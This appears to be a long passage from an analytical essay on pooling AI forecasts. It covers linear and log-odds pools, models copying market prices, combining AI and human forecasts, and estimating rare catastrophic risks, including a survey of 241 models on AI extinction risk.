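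Tournament results give some support for giving the models more evidence. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* newsletter, prize-winning bots used about 1.7 different research sources on average and the others used 1.0, while no single search provider did consistently better than the rest. This fits the evidence view, on which another source of facts should help even if the forecasting model stays the same. But the correlation may not be causal, because people who pay for a second source probably also spend more time on the rest of the bot.

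### When one more model helps

The conflicting results fit together once one works out when a new model improves a linear pool. Let V be the pool's average squared error with n members, W the newcomer's average squared error and C the average product of the two errors. The new pool's error is n/(n + 1) times the old pool's plus 1/(n + 1) times the newcomer's. Squaring this and averaging over questions gives

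(n²V + 2nC + W) / (n + 1)²,

which is lower than V when

W + 2nC < (2n + 1)V.

If the new model is as accurate as the pool, W equals V and the condition becomes C < V, so adding the model helps unless its errors are exactly the same as the pool's. If the new model is less accurate, its errors must differ more from the pool's for it to help. Suppose ten models have a pooled Brier score of 0.10 and an eleventh model scores 0.20 alone. Adding it helps only if C is below 0.095, which means a correlation below 0.67 between its errors and the pool's.

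Chance in the outcomes makes the test harder to pass. If 0.08 of each score comes from chance that no forecaster could foresee, that 0.08 is also part of C. Departures from the best possible forecast then contribute 0.02 to the pool's score and 0.12 to the newcomer's. The newcomer improves the pool only if its departures and the pool's have a correlation below about 0.31. In the rough estimate from Spiro's data, the departures of leading models had a correlation of 0.5. A much weaker model that learned from similar text is therefore more likely to harm a strong pool than to improve it. This is consistent with the decline beyond ten bots, although Metaculus used medians rather than averages.

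The evidence view is therefore wrong that forecasts improve steadily as models are added, though they may still improve steadily as the models find more separate facts. The one-opinion view is nearly right about copies of a single model and about the best bots, but it can't explain why a differently trained model such as Grok 4 was hard to replace, or why Claude's low answers improved the subway estimate. The averaging view is right that the pooled forecast settles as the roster grows, but the value it settles on depends on the roster. In summer 2026, the pooled forecast from all 274 bots was much worse than the one from the best ten.

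The same thing can happen to a forecast that people follow from week to week. Suppose a company withdraws the model that gave the rate cut a probability of 0.90, and its replacement gives 0.60 based on the same news. The linear pool drops from 0.70 to 0.64 on a day when nothing happened at the central bank. The builder can separate the effect of the new model from the effect of news by running the old and new rosters side by side for a while and publishing both forecasts. If the old roster still gives 0.70 on the day of the switch, the whole drop comes from the change of model.

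## Whether AI pools add anything to the human forecasts they read

A pooled forecast can also move because human forecasts have moved. Suppose traders raise the market price of the rate cut from 0.60 to 0.66, and all five models read that price before they answer. The pool will probably rise too, but a planner who already watches the market learns nothing from the rise. Models find human forecasts in news articles and on prediction-market websites, and some benchmarks include them in the prompt. A pool that relies on these forecasts is partly an estimate of what people think.

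Researchers have two ways to measure how much AI pools add to the human forecasts they read. They can withhold the human forecast and see how much accuracy the models lose, or combine the AI and human forecasts and see whether the result is more accurate than the human forecast alone.

### When models see the human forecast

In Study 2 of their 2024 paper, Schoenegger and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2 forecast questions from the Metaculus tournament before and after seeing the median human forecast. Seeing the median improved the models' accuracy by 17% to 28%. A plain average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still, so the models used the median less well than a formula that gives it half the weight. The improvement leaves open whether the models' forecasts could make the human median more accurate.

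Some later models mostly copied the market prices in their prompts. ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. The model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point.

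*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much accuracy AI models gain by copying the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without it, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models lost accuracy by adjusting it.

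Dominus also compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price. After allowing for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. But the benchmark uses the price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompts. An entry that copied the older price would therefore have a Brier score about 0.008 worse than the newer price. About a quarter of the entries on the public leaderboard beat the older price, though that count isn't adjusted for luck.

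The two entries that came closest to beating the fresher price were Cassi's system, by 0.022, and the superforecasters' median, by 0.017. Dominus argues that these two need no correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out for its high rank on market questions. The superforecasters had also seen the prices.

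### When models don't see it

Douven's fifteen models could neither search nor see market prices. On the 208 original questions, their mean forecast had a Brier score of 0.266, compared with 0.098 for Manifold's closing price. Douven found that every model still did worse than the market price from the date its training data ended, with a Brier score 1.6 to 2.6 times as high. Douven used the opening price for markets with no trades by that date, but leaving those markets out hardly changed the average ratio.

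The matching is imperfect for the newest models. The latest training data ended in August 2025, by which time three quarters of the questions had resolved. For those questions, the "matched" price is the closing price, set when traders often nearly knew the answer. The comparison for the whole pool also uses August 2025 prices, although training data for twelve of the fifteen models ended in January 2025 or earlier. The market's lead over the three OpenAI models is better evidence, since only 27 questions had resolved before their data ended. Douven concludes that traders are better at combining scattered knowledge. Since he never combined the market's forecasts with the models', his results can't show whether the models' forecasts contained information that the traders had missed.

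Search changes the picture. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 76 ForecastBench questions that came from prediction markets, with and without the price:

| Forecast | Brier score, price withheld | Brier score, price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| System with search | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Market price alone | | 0.096 |

The model without search did worse than the price even when it was given the price. The search-based system did better than the price without seeing it, and better still when given it. Its lead of 0.011 over the price could easily be chance, because there were only 76 questions. The superforecasters' lead over the price on the same questions was twice as large, and even that had a p-value of 0.07.

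Alur and colleagues blocked the websites of the largest prediction markets in these tests, but human forecasts can still reach an AI through other sources. News articles quote betting odds and economists' predictions, and some questions have other markets, such as interest-rate futures, which imply a probability for a rate decision. The Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its explanation for one forecast included the statement that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment also reports that before the September 2025 cut, its superforecasters were at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI dipped below 90. All three gave a cut a high probability, so that meeting does little to show which forecasts best, and the whole test covers only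 a dozen or so decisions.

Another weakness of backtests is that a search can return a page updated after the event. Alur and colleagues estimated that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced the forecast with 50% on every question with several suspicious results, the overall score worsened by less than 0.001. They also ran the system in August 2025 on markets that were still open, which rules out leaks. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 without seeing prices and the market scored 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to establish a difference. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than always answering 50%.

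### The weight an AI forecast gets beside the price

An AI forecast can be less accurate than the price and still improve on it. Let A be the AI's Brier score, M the market's, and C the average product of their errors. If the combination gives the AI a weight of w and the price 1 − w, its score is w²A + (1 − w)²M + 2w(1 − w)C, which is lowest when

w = (M − C) / (A + M − 2C).

The best weight on the AI is therefore positive whenever C is below M. If a model copies the price and adds random noise, C equals M and the best weight is zero, even if its forecasts track the market closely.

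Alur and colleagues fitted this weight on a harder set of questions about politics, economics and technology from busy markets. The system scored 0.126 and the price 0.111. The best combination gave the system a weight of 0.33 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.47) and scored 0.106. These figures imply that C was about 0.096 and that the system and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. If the price of the rate cut is 0.60 and the AI pool's forecast is 0.70, these weights give a combined forecast of 0.63.

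The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each asked about on five dates, so intervals that treat the dates as separate events would be too narrow. Part of the AI forecast's weight in the regression could also come from market prices that were too extreme, since even a constant 50% forecast would get some weight by pulling those prices toward the middle. Correcting the price against past outcomes before adding the AI forecast would separate this effect from new information, but the regression used only the raw price and the AI forecast.

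On the 76 easier questions, the weights were reversed, with 0.87 for the system and 0.14 for the price, and the combination scored 0.079, worse than the system's 0.075. The system had already seen the price when it scored 0.075, so this comparison doesn't support Alur and colleagues' conclusion that the price added nothing. The table above is better evidence, since it shows that the system's score improved from 0.085 to 0.075 when it was given the price.

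*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, 2026) reports a tournament of predictions about new ventures in which neither pooled forecasts nor teams of people and AI beat the best single model.

If every member of a pool has read the price, the price also becomes the reference point for extremizing. With a price of 0.60 and a log-odds pool of 0.70, extremizing by a factor of 1.73 gives 0.76, compared with 0.81 when the reference point is 0.50.

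### Why better models agree more with people

Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber (2026) report an "accuracy-correlation effect" in *Crowdsourced versus large language models forecasting*. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, more accurate language-model forecasts also tend to correlate more strongly with pooled human forecasts. The more accurate models may be copying human forecasts more closely, but the same pattern would appear if models and people approached the right answer separately.

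Suppose the best possible forecasts vary across questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, and the human pool typically misses them by 10 points. A model that typically misses by 30 points, with errors independent of the human pool's, would have a correlation of 0.67 with the pool. If the model's errors were still independent but typically 10 points, the correlation would be 0.90, even if the model had never seen a human forecast. Averaging this more accurate model with the human pool would improve the Brier score by 0.005, whereas averaging in a copy of the human pool would change nothing.

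A very high correlation can still be evidence of copying. In this example, if GPT-4.5 did not copy the human forecasts, a correlation of 0.994 would require both the model and the people to be typically within about 2 points of the best possible forecast. That is hard to believe of GPT-4.5 on questions about wars and epidemics. Copying is the better explanation, especially since 26 of the model's forecasts match the human ones exactly.

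The evidence suggests that systems that search both borrow from human forecasts and add something of their own. On 1,750 open markets whose prices Alur and colleagues withheld, search cut the system's typical distance from the price from 30 points to 23. The system could have got closer by reading the same news as the traders, or by reading articles that quoted the odds. Alur and colleagues treat closeness to the price as a sign of accuracy, which is usually sensible, but it penalizes a system that correctly spots a mispriced contract. The weight of 0.33 is stronger evidence that a good system can add something of its own than any correlation is.

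### Whether people have started to follow the models

Models can also influence people. In Study 2 of *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. He compared the community's forecast just before that month with its forecast just after February 1, 2023, to see whether it had moved toward what language models later predicted.

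The community's forecasts tended to shift in the direction of the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. But human and model forecasts both move toward the truth as news comes in. After Spiro controlled for the actual outcome, a model forecast 40 points above the community's corresponded to a shift of only about 1 point toward the model, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36). The 95% interval ran from 1 point away from the model to 3 points toward it. By Spiro's calculation, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he measured, and would have needed about 500 questions to be reliable.

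The timing further weakens the result. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the three models whose influence he measured, came out in 2024, so nobody could have consulted them in February 2023. The study gives almost no evidence about forecasters in 2026, who can ask a model about every question.

Spiro's Study 3 compared how far people and models leaned towards "yes" on questions in five topics. Before ChatGPT, their biases across topics had a correlation of 0.87, and both overestimated the likelihood of technology events by 25 points. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. Spiro suggests that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data.

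Five topics are too few to support this, and the change in the correlation was not significant. The 0.87 may also have a simpler cause. Spiro gives one set of model leans for both periods, and about three quarters of the questions behind it date from before ChatGPT, so the models and the earlier human forecasters were mostly judged on the same events. If few of the 16 earlier technology events happened to occur, both would appear to have overestimated technology. The later period had only eight technology questions, so chance could have produced the opposite result there.

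Schoenegger and a partly different team tested more directly how people respond to AI advice, giving 991 participants six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. Those whose assistant gave forecasting advice were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group with a weaker model that offered no numerical predictions. The gain appeared even when the assistant was designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates, so the participants probably did more than copy its numbers. With only six questions, though, the size of the gain depends heavily on how those six events turned out.

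If traders and forecasters consult AI systems before they act, it becomes harder to test whether AI pools add information. Suppose an AI pool finds a reason to expect a rate cut, and traders who read its forecast buy until the price reflects that reason. A test that combines the pool's forecast with the price will then give the pool no weight, although the information came from the pool. To measure the pool's contribution, researchers would need human forecasts recorded before anyone had consulted a model.

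## Pooled AI forecasts of rare and unprecedented risks

Researchers could use human forecasts recorded before anyone had consulted a model to test a pool's forecasts of interest rates. Such human forecasts would be much less useful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because people have no track record of predicting one either. Suppose five models estimate the probability of such a catastrophe in the next year at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The last column of the table shows what preventing a $10 billion loss would be worth to a planner who multiplies the loss by its probability.

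| Rule | Rate cut | Catastrophe | Value of preventing the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70% | 5.3% | $532 million |
| Median | 70% | 1.0% | $100 million |
| Log-odds pool | 72% | 1.4% | $144 million |
| Log-odds pool, extremized by 1.73 from 50% | 84% | 0.07% | $7 million |

For the rate cut, the highest result is 1.2 times the lowest. For the catastrophe, it is about 80 times the lowest.

The mean depends almost entirely on the largest answers. The model that answered 20% contributes 4 of the 5.3 percentage points, and if the lowest answer had been 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be 5.3%. The log-odds pool would fall from 1.4% to 0.6%, because on its scale a move from 0.1% to 0.001% is about as large as a move from 50% to 99%. A single answer of 0% would bring the log-odds pool to 0%, whatever the other four models answered. Extremizing by 1.73 raises the odds to the power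 1.73, which changes odds near 1 only a little but turns odds of 1 in 68 into 1 in 1,500.

The four views of the target now lead to conflicting recommendations. If the pool is an average of beliefs, it is 5.3%. A planner who thinks each model equally likely to be right should also use 5.3%, because the expected loss is then the average of the five expected losses. On the evidence view, the pooler should extremize away from the base rate, but nobody has a count of past cases from which to estimate that rate. Extremizing by a factor of 1.73 from a reference point of 0.1% raises the log-odds pool to 9.4%, whereas extremizing from 50% lowers it to 0.07%.

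On the calibration view, the planner needs a correction fitted to past outcomes, which come from ordinary questions. A Platt slope of 1.73 moves a 60% forecast to 67%, and a slope of 0.5 moves it to 55%. The same slopes move a 1% forecast to 0.035% and 9%, respectively. If the five answers are noisy readings of one shared opinion, that opinion is probably around 1%, but the answers don't show whether it is a good one.

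Some systems cannot produce a forecast low enough for a small risk. Aitchison and colleagues kept their pooled forecasts between 5% and 95%. This is a sensible precaution on tournament questions, but a pool with that limit would assign any catastrophe a probability of at least 5%.

### How many outcomes it would take

Testing whether events that a pool puts at 1% really happen 3% of the time takes about 290 independent questions. If the true rate is 3%, the observed frequency among n questions has a standard error of √(0.03 × 0.97/n), and at n = 290 the 2-point gap equals two standard errors. With 300 questions, about three events should happen if the true rate is 1% and about nine if it is 3%. Someone who concludes "3%" after six or more events and "1%" after fewer will still be wrong about one time in ten. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% takes about 3,000 questions, ten times as many.

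The extremes in the table are easier to tell apart. If the right figure were 5.3%, 55 questions would pass with no event only about one time in twenty. But the questions must cover comparable risks, each with its own outcome. Observing one risk once a year would take 55 years to produce that many outcomes, and 300 years to produce 300. A builder could instead score 300 different risks in a single year, but the result would hold only for that mixture of risks and might be of little use for judging the one the planner cares about.

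The usual score, the Brier score, also hides mistakes about rare events. If the catastrophe does not happen, a forecast of 5.3% scores 0.003 and a forecast of 0.07% scores almost exactly 0. A builder who picks a roster by its average benchmark score therefore learns almost nothing about which roster handles rare events well. Scoring fails completely for human extinction, because nobody would be left to record a "yes". Every extinction question that anyone scores will have resolved "no", so the lowest forecast will always score best.

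Human forecasters have run into the same problem. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on threats to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Yet the experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Thirty-eight questions are too few to prove the groups equally skilled, and the results give no reason to prefer either group's extinction estimate.

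### What 241 models say about AI risk

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the largest published pool of AI forecasts on a catastrophic risk. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered, without web search, and Kauk averaged the five answers. At default settings, the median forecast was 10.0% and the mean was 10.2%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%.

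In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Using the mean instead of the median therefore roughly triples the researchers' pooled estimate but barely changes the models'. A log-odds pool of the researchers' answers is undefined because some of them answered 0% and others 100%.

The models agree closely enough that treating their 241 answers as independent gives the 10% estimate a standard error of 0.3 points. That is a fair measure of how precisely Kauk has estimated the average answer of the models on one commercial platform to one English prompt, but it doesn't measure how close 10% is to the actual risk. Of the models' written explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and Kauk concludes that the answers probably echo the models' training data,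 including published expert polls. If the models learned from the same few polls and essays, their 241 answers provide roughly as much evidence as those sources do, and would agree just as closely if the sources were wrong by a factor of ten.

Two of Kauk's findings fit less well with the idea that models only repeat their training text. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model priced at $0.03 per million input tokens to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best guesses, but it raised the upper end of their 90% intervals, by 2.7 percentage points at the maximum setting compared with the medium one. Kauk suggests that more capable models may draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but says the data do not show this. A more ordinary explanation is that larger models have absorbed more of the writing about AI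 risk.

Newer models agree more closely with one another. The standard deviation across models was 5.5 points for those released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 points for those released from then on, with no detectable change in the average. The models could be converging because they are getting closer to the right answer or because they are relying on the same text.

### Disagreement between models and uncertainty about the event

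Forecasts can have a narrow spread and still be very uncertain. If all five models in the catastrophe example had answered 1%, the spread would be zero, but the planner still wouldn't know whether the catastrophe would happen or whether 1% was the right figure. It would also be a mistake to report from the models' actual answers that the risk is "between 0.1% and 20%", because the right figure could lie outside that range.

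The spread does matter to a planner who faces the same risk repeatedly. Suppose the annual risk never changes and one of the five models is exactly right, but nobody knows which. The chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe is then 71%, compared with 58% if the annual risk were certainly 5.3%. Ten years without a catastrophe would also lower the pooled forecast for the eleventh to 1.9%, because they would be strong evidence against the 20% forecast. If the risk were certainly 5.3%, the forecast would stay at 5.3%. A planner who receives only the pooled 5.3% cannot tell which case applies, and so does not know how much to lower the forecast after ten years without a catastrophe.

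Before trusting the mean, the planner would also want to know whether the fifth model gives 20% to every alarming event. The planner can check this by asking it about rare events with well-measured frequencies, much as the question about Nixon provided a check on the two professors. If the model gives 20% to something that happens once in a thousand years, its forecasts should no longer get the same weight as the others.

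### A million forecasts by people

Human forecasting platforms have resolved enough questions to show where crowds go wrong. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026; preprint, published in PNAS in October) analyzed about a million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, across twelve subject areas and horizons from hours to years. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated, a result that Tabarrok (2026) praised in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*.

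The published abstract, which Tabarrok quotes, is more cautious about "highly consequential areas", where a finer analysis found systematic over- and underestimation. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), an Israeli news report on the study, the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated it for events involving elections. Calibration was good by a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, forecasts improved mainly because participants got better at separating the events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

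This result is encouraging for a pool of AI models on ordinary questions but worrying on questions about war. Models that read market prices will repeat the exaggeration. Lowering every technology forecast to correct for it would fit the platforms' average record but make forecasts of AI milestones worse. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

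The study is also of little use for estimating small probabilities over long periods, because markets estimate them poorly. Suppose a contract on a catastrophe within ten years trades at 3 cents and a trader is sure it should trade at zero. Buying the opposite contract for 97 cents earns 3 cents after ten years, or about 0.3% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account earns more, so traders have little reason to push the price down. Metaculus avoids this problem because it doesn't use money, but *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* cites an analysis finding that Metaculus predictions also become less accurate as the time to resolution grows. Longer-term questions may just be harder, so that finding doesn't show that forecasters handle them less skilfully.

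### Conditional forecasts

Most planning about a rare risk depends on "if". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts gave the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They answered once for a future with slow AI progress up to 2030 and once for one with rapid progress:

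| Median expert forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, a forecaster who accepted both figures for 2100 and thought rapid progress 25% likely would put the overall risk at 4%, and one who thought it 50% likely would put it at 6%. They would agree on how dangerous AI is at each rate of progress and disagree only about how fast it will advance. A pool of unconditional forecasts mixes disagreement about danger with disagreement about speed. If forecasters keep underestimating AI progress, they will give the rapid case too little weight, and their overall figure will be too low even if both conditional forecasts are right.

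AI systems would be a cheap source of conditional forecasts, but it is unclear how good those forecasts would be. Alexander discussed the question with people at the institute in November 2026. He suggests that AI systems did badly in the institute's test about a year earlier because they did not fully grasp the concept of a conditional forecast. The researchers expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters. They were preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure of the systems' ability within months.

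Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a planner who wants to know what a policy would do. Suppose AI turns out to be dangerous in half of all possible futures, and governments restrict its release only in those. Restriction cuts the risk of catastrophe there from 8% to 4%. In the safe futures, the risk is 0.5%. The correct conditional forecasts are then 4% if governments restrict AI and 0.5% if they don't, even though restriction halves the risk wherever governments try it. To estimate the policy's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that differ only in the policy. Alexander describes doing this by having an AI forecast many combinations of background conditions, more than a human panel could handle. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has tested how well it works. The institute is testing this kind of forecasting on Freeciv, a computer strategy game,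 where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and watch what follows.

Conditional forecasts can also make part of a long-range forecast checkable. From 2022 to 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute experimented with "conditional trees", a way of generating forecasting questions that are informative about a distant risk. Suppose a model gives a warning event a 4% chance of happening within three years, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the warning comes and 0.2% if it doesn't. Together these give a risk of about 1%. After three years the planner will know whether the warning came, and the forecast will become either 20% or 0.2%. Scores on many such warnings would test probabilities like the 4%, but not those like the 20% or the 0.2%.

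### Simulated expert panels

Most practical work on AI pools for unobservable risks adapts the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of each other's views and revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each playing a different kind of specialist. Since the risks have no known answers, they tested the panel on quantities with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a set of computer-security tasks and had the panel estimate it from the other agents' results.

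The typical error for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other results. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tasks, the estimates lost most or all of their value, which is consistent with the panel having used that information. An error of 5 points is small for a success rate of 50%, but it is five times the size of a 1% risk. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The panels agreed with human experts on most quantities and differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain.

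Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used simulated experts on a larger scale. They built nine models of cyberattacks, each of which combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage into an expected annual loss. Nine human experts also made estimates for one of the models. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance of success, but the simulated experts often gave much lower estimates of AI's effect on the other three quantities, which have no upper limit, and their total risk was lower. Because the models multiply these quantities, lowering three of them by 30% each cuts the total to about a third. The simulated experts' estimates were also less uncertain, especially for more capable AI.

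Murray and colleagues combined the human experts' results as a mixture of their full distributions, which is the linear pool applied to a range of losses. The combined distribution therefore still shows the experts' disagreement. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### Why use a pool anyway

The alternative to a pooled AI forecast of a rare risk is usually one adviser's guess or no estimate at all. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months, whereas Kauk started all 3,330 queries on a single day. A town council or a small hospital lacks the resources to run a Delphi study with people.

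AI panels are also cheap to rerun, so they can be used to find mistakes. When their panel disagreed with human experts about ransomware, Lorenz and Fritz read its reasons, traced the gap to an ambiguity in the question, reworded the question and got consistent estimates. For sea-level rise, they gave a panel observations published after the original human study to see how its estimates changed. Removing a piece of evidence and rerunning the panel shows whether the estimate depends on it. This is a better test than reading the panel's reasons, because a model's written explanation may not describe how it reached its number.

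Pooled forecasts can be useful for comparing risks even when each forecast is wrong. If every model in a fixed roster overstates the odds of a catastrophe by the same factor, the log-odds pool overstates them by that factor too. The factor cancels in the ratio of this year's odds to last year's, or of one risk's odds to another's. A pool that moves from 1.4% to 2.8% could therefore be good evidence that the risk has doubled, even if both figures are wrong. This holds only while the bias, roster and prompts stay the same. Because each model's training data is fixed, the change must also come from new evidence that the builder supplies.

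Harford (2026) argues in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that much of the value of a scenario exercise comes from experts and decision makers thinking through the possibilities together, and that a planner who relies only on an AI forecast misses this. For a risk where the forecast is this unreliable, thinking through the possibilities may be more valuable than the forecast itself.

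### What to publish with the number

A planner who reads "AI models put the risk at 1.4%" needs several facts to interpret the figure, starting with the exact question the models were asked. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, looked back at old long-range forecasts and found many that nobody can now mark right or wrong. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasts of AI catastrophe have the same weakness. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that people who quote their "p(doom)", or probability of doom, may mean literal extinction or something less. Kauk's question had no deadline, so it can resolve "yes" but never "no".

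The report should then list the models, with their versions and settings, the number of answers from each, and how missing answers were handled. It should include the full prompt and the evidence given to the models, and state whether they could see human forecasts of the same risk. It should also name the pooling rule and state whether the builder chose it before seeing the answers. The pooled figure can vary eightyfold depending on the rule, so someone who picks the rule afterwards can largely choose the result.

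The raw forecasts matter most because anyone who has them can pool them by a different rule. Listing the five forecasts, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, takes less space than a sentence about the pooled 1.4%, and it shows that the highest is 200 times the lowest. Kauk published the prompts, raw responses and code. *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), from Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, shows forecasts from three AI systems beside those of experts and the Metaculus community. It includes the systems' reasoning and the dates of the community snapshot and of the check for resolved questions.

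If the builder recalibrated the pool, readers also need to see which questions the correction was fitted to and how many of them had pooled forecasts as low as the one being reported. If the builder used 2,000 questions but only 12 had a pooled forecast below 2%, the correction is a guess in the range where the catastrophe forecast falls.
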